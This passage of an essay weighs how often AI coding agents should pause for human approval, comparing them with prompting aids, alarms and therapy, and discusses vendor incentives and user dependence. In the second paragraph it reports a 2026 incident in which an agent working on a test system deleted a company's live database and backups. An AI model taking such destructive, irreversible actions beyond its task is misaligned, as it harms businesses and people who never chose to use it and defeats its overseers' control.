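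The tasks are also much more open-ended. COACH's designers could list five steps and put a penalty on each prompt, but nobody can list everything an engineer might mean by "clean up" or set a utility for every command an agent might invent. This makes thresholds harder to calculate and simple limits more useful, such as forbidding the agent to delete anything on the shared server without asking.

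An agent's mistake can harm people who never agreed to use it, whereas a false prompt to use soap bothers only the man who receives it. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a test version of the company's system, deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its developer service are irreversible, but one such action can do more harm than thousands of unnecessary questions. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* can accept risks for himself but not for other teams. He lets the agent run without approvals for all his own coding, but goes back to checking each item when the work affects them.

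Vendors' incentives also differ, because an alarm's maker has a reason to make it go off too often, while a company that earns more when people use its agent more has a reason to make the agent pause less. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that teams who use it submit about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. That may benefit those teams, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that fewer pauses needn't make an agent less safe.

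The conflict of interest is greater when it comes to users' skills. A therapist who gradually withdraws her prompts has succeeded when the client no longer needs her, but a software company may lose a subscriber when a user no longer needs its assistant. The company may make people dependent without intending to, because if it adjusts the assistant to increase use or accepted suggestions, it can't learn from those measures when to help less. It could find out by occasionally withholding help, with users' agreement, much as a prompter could delay some of its prompts.
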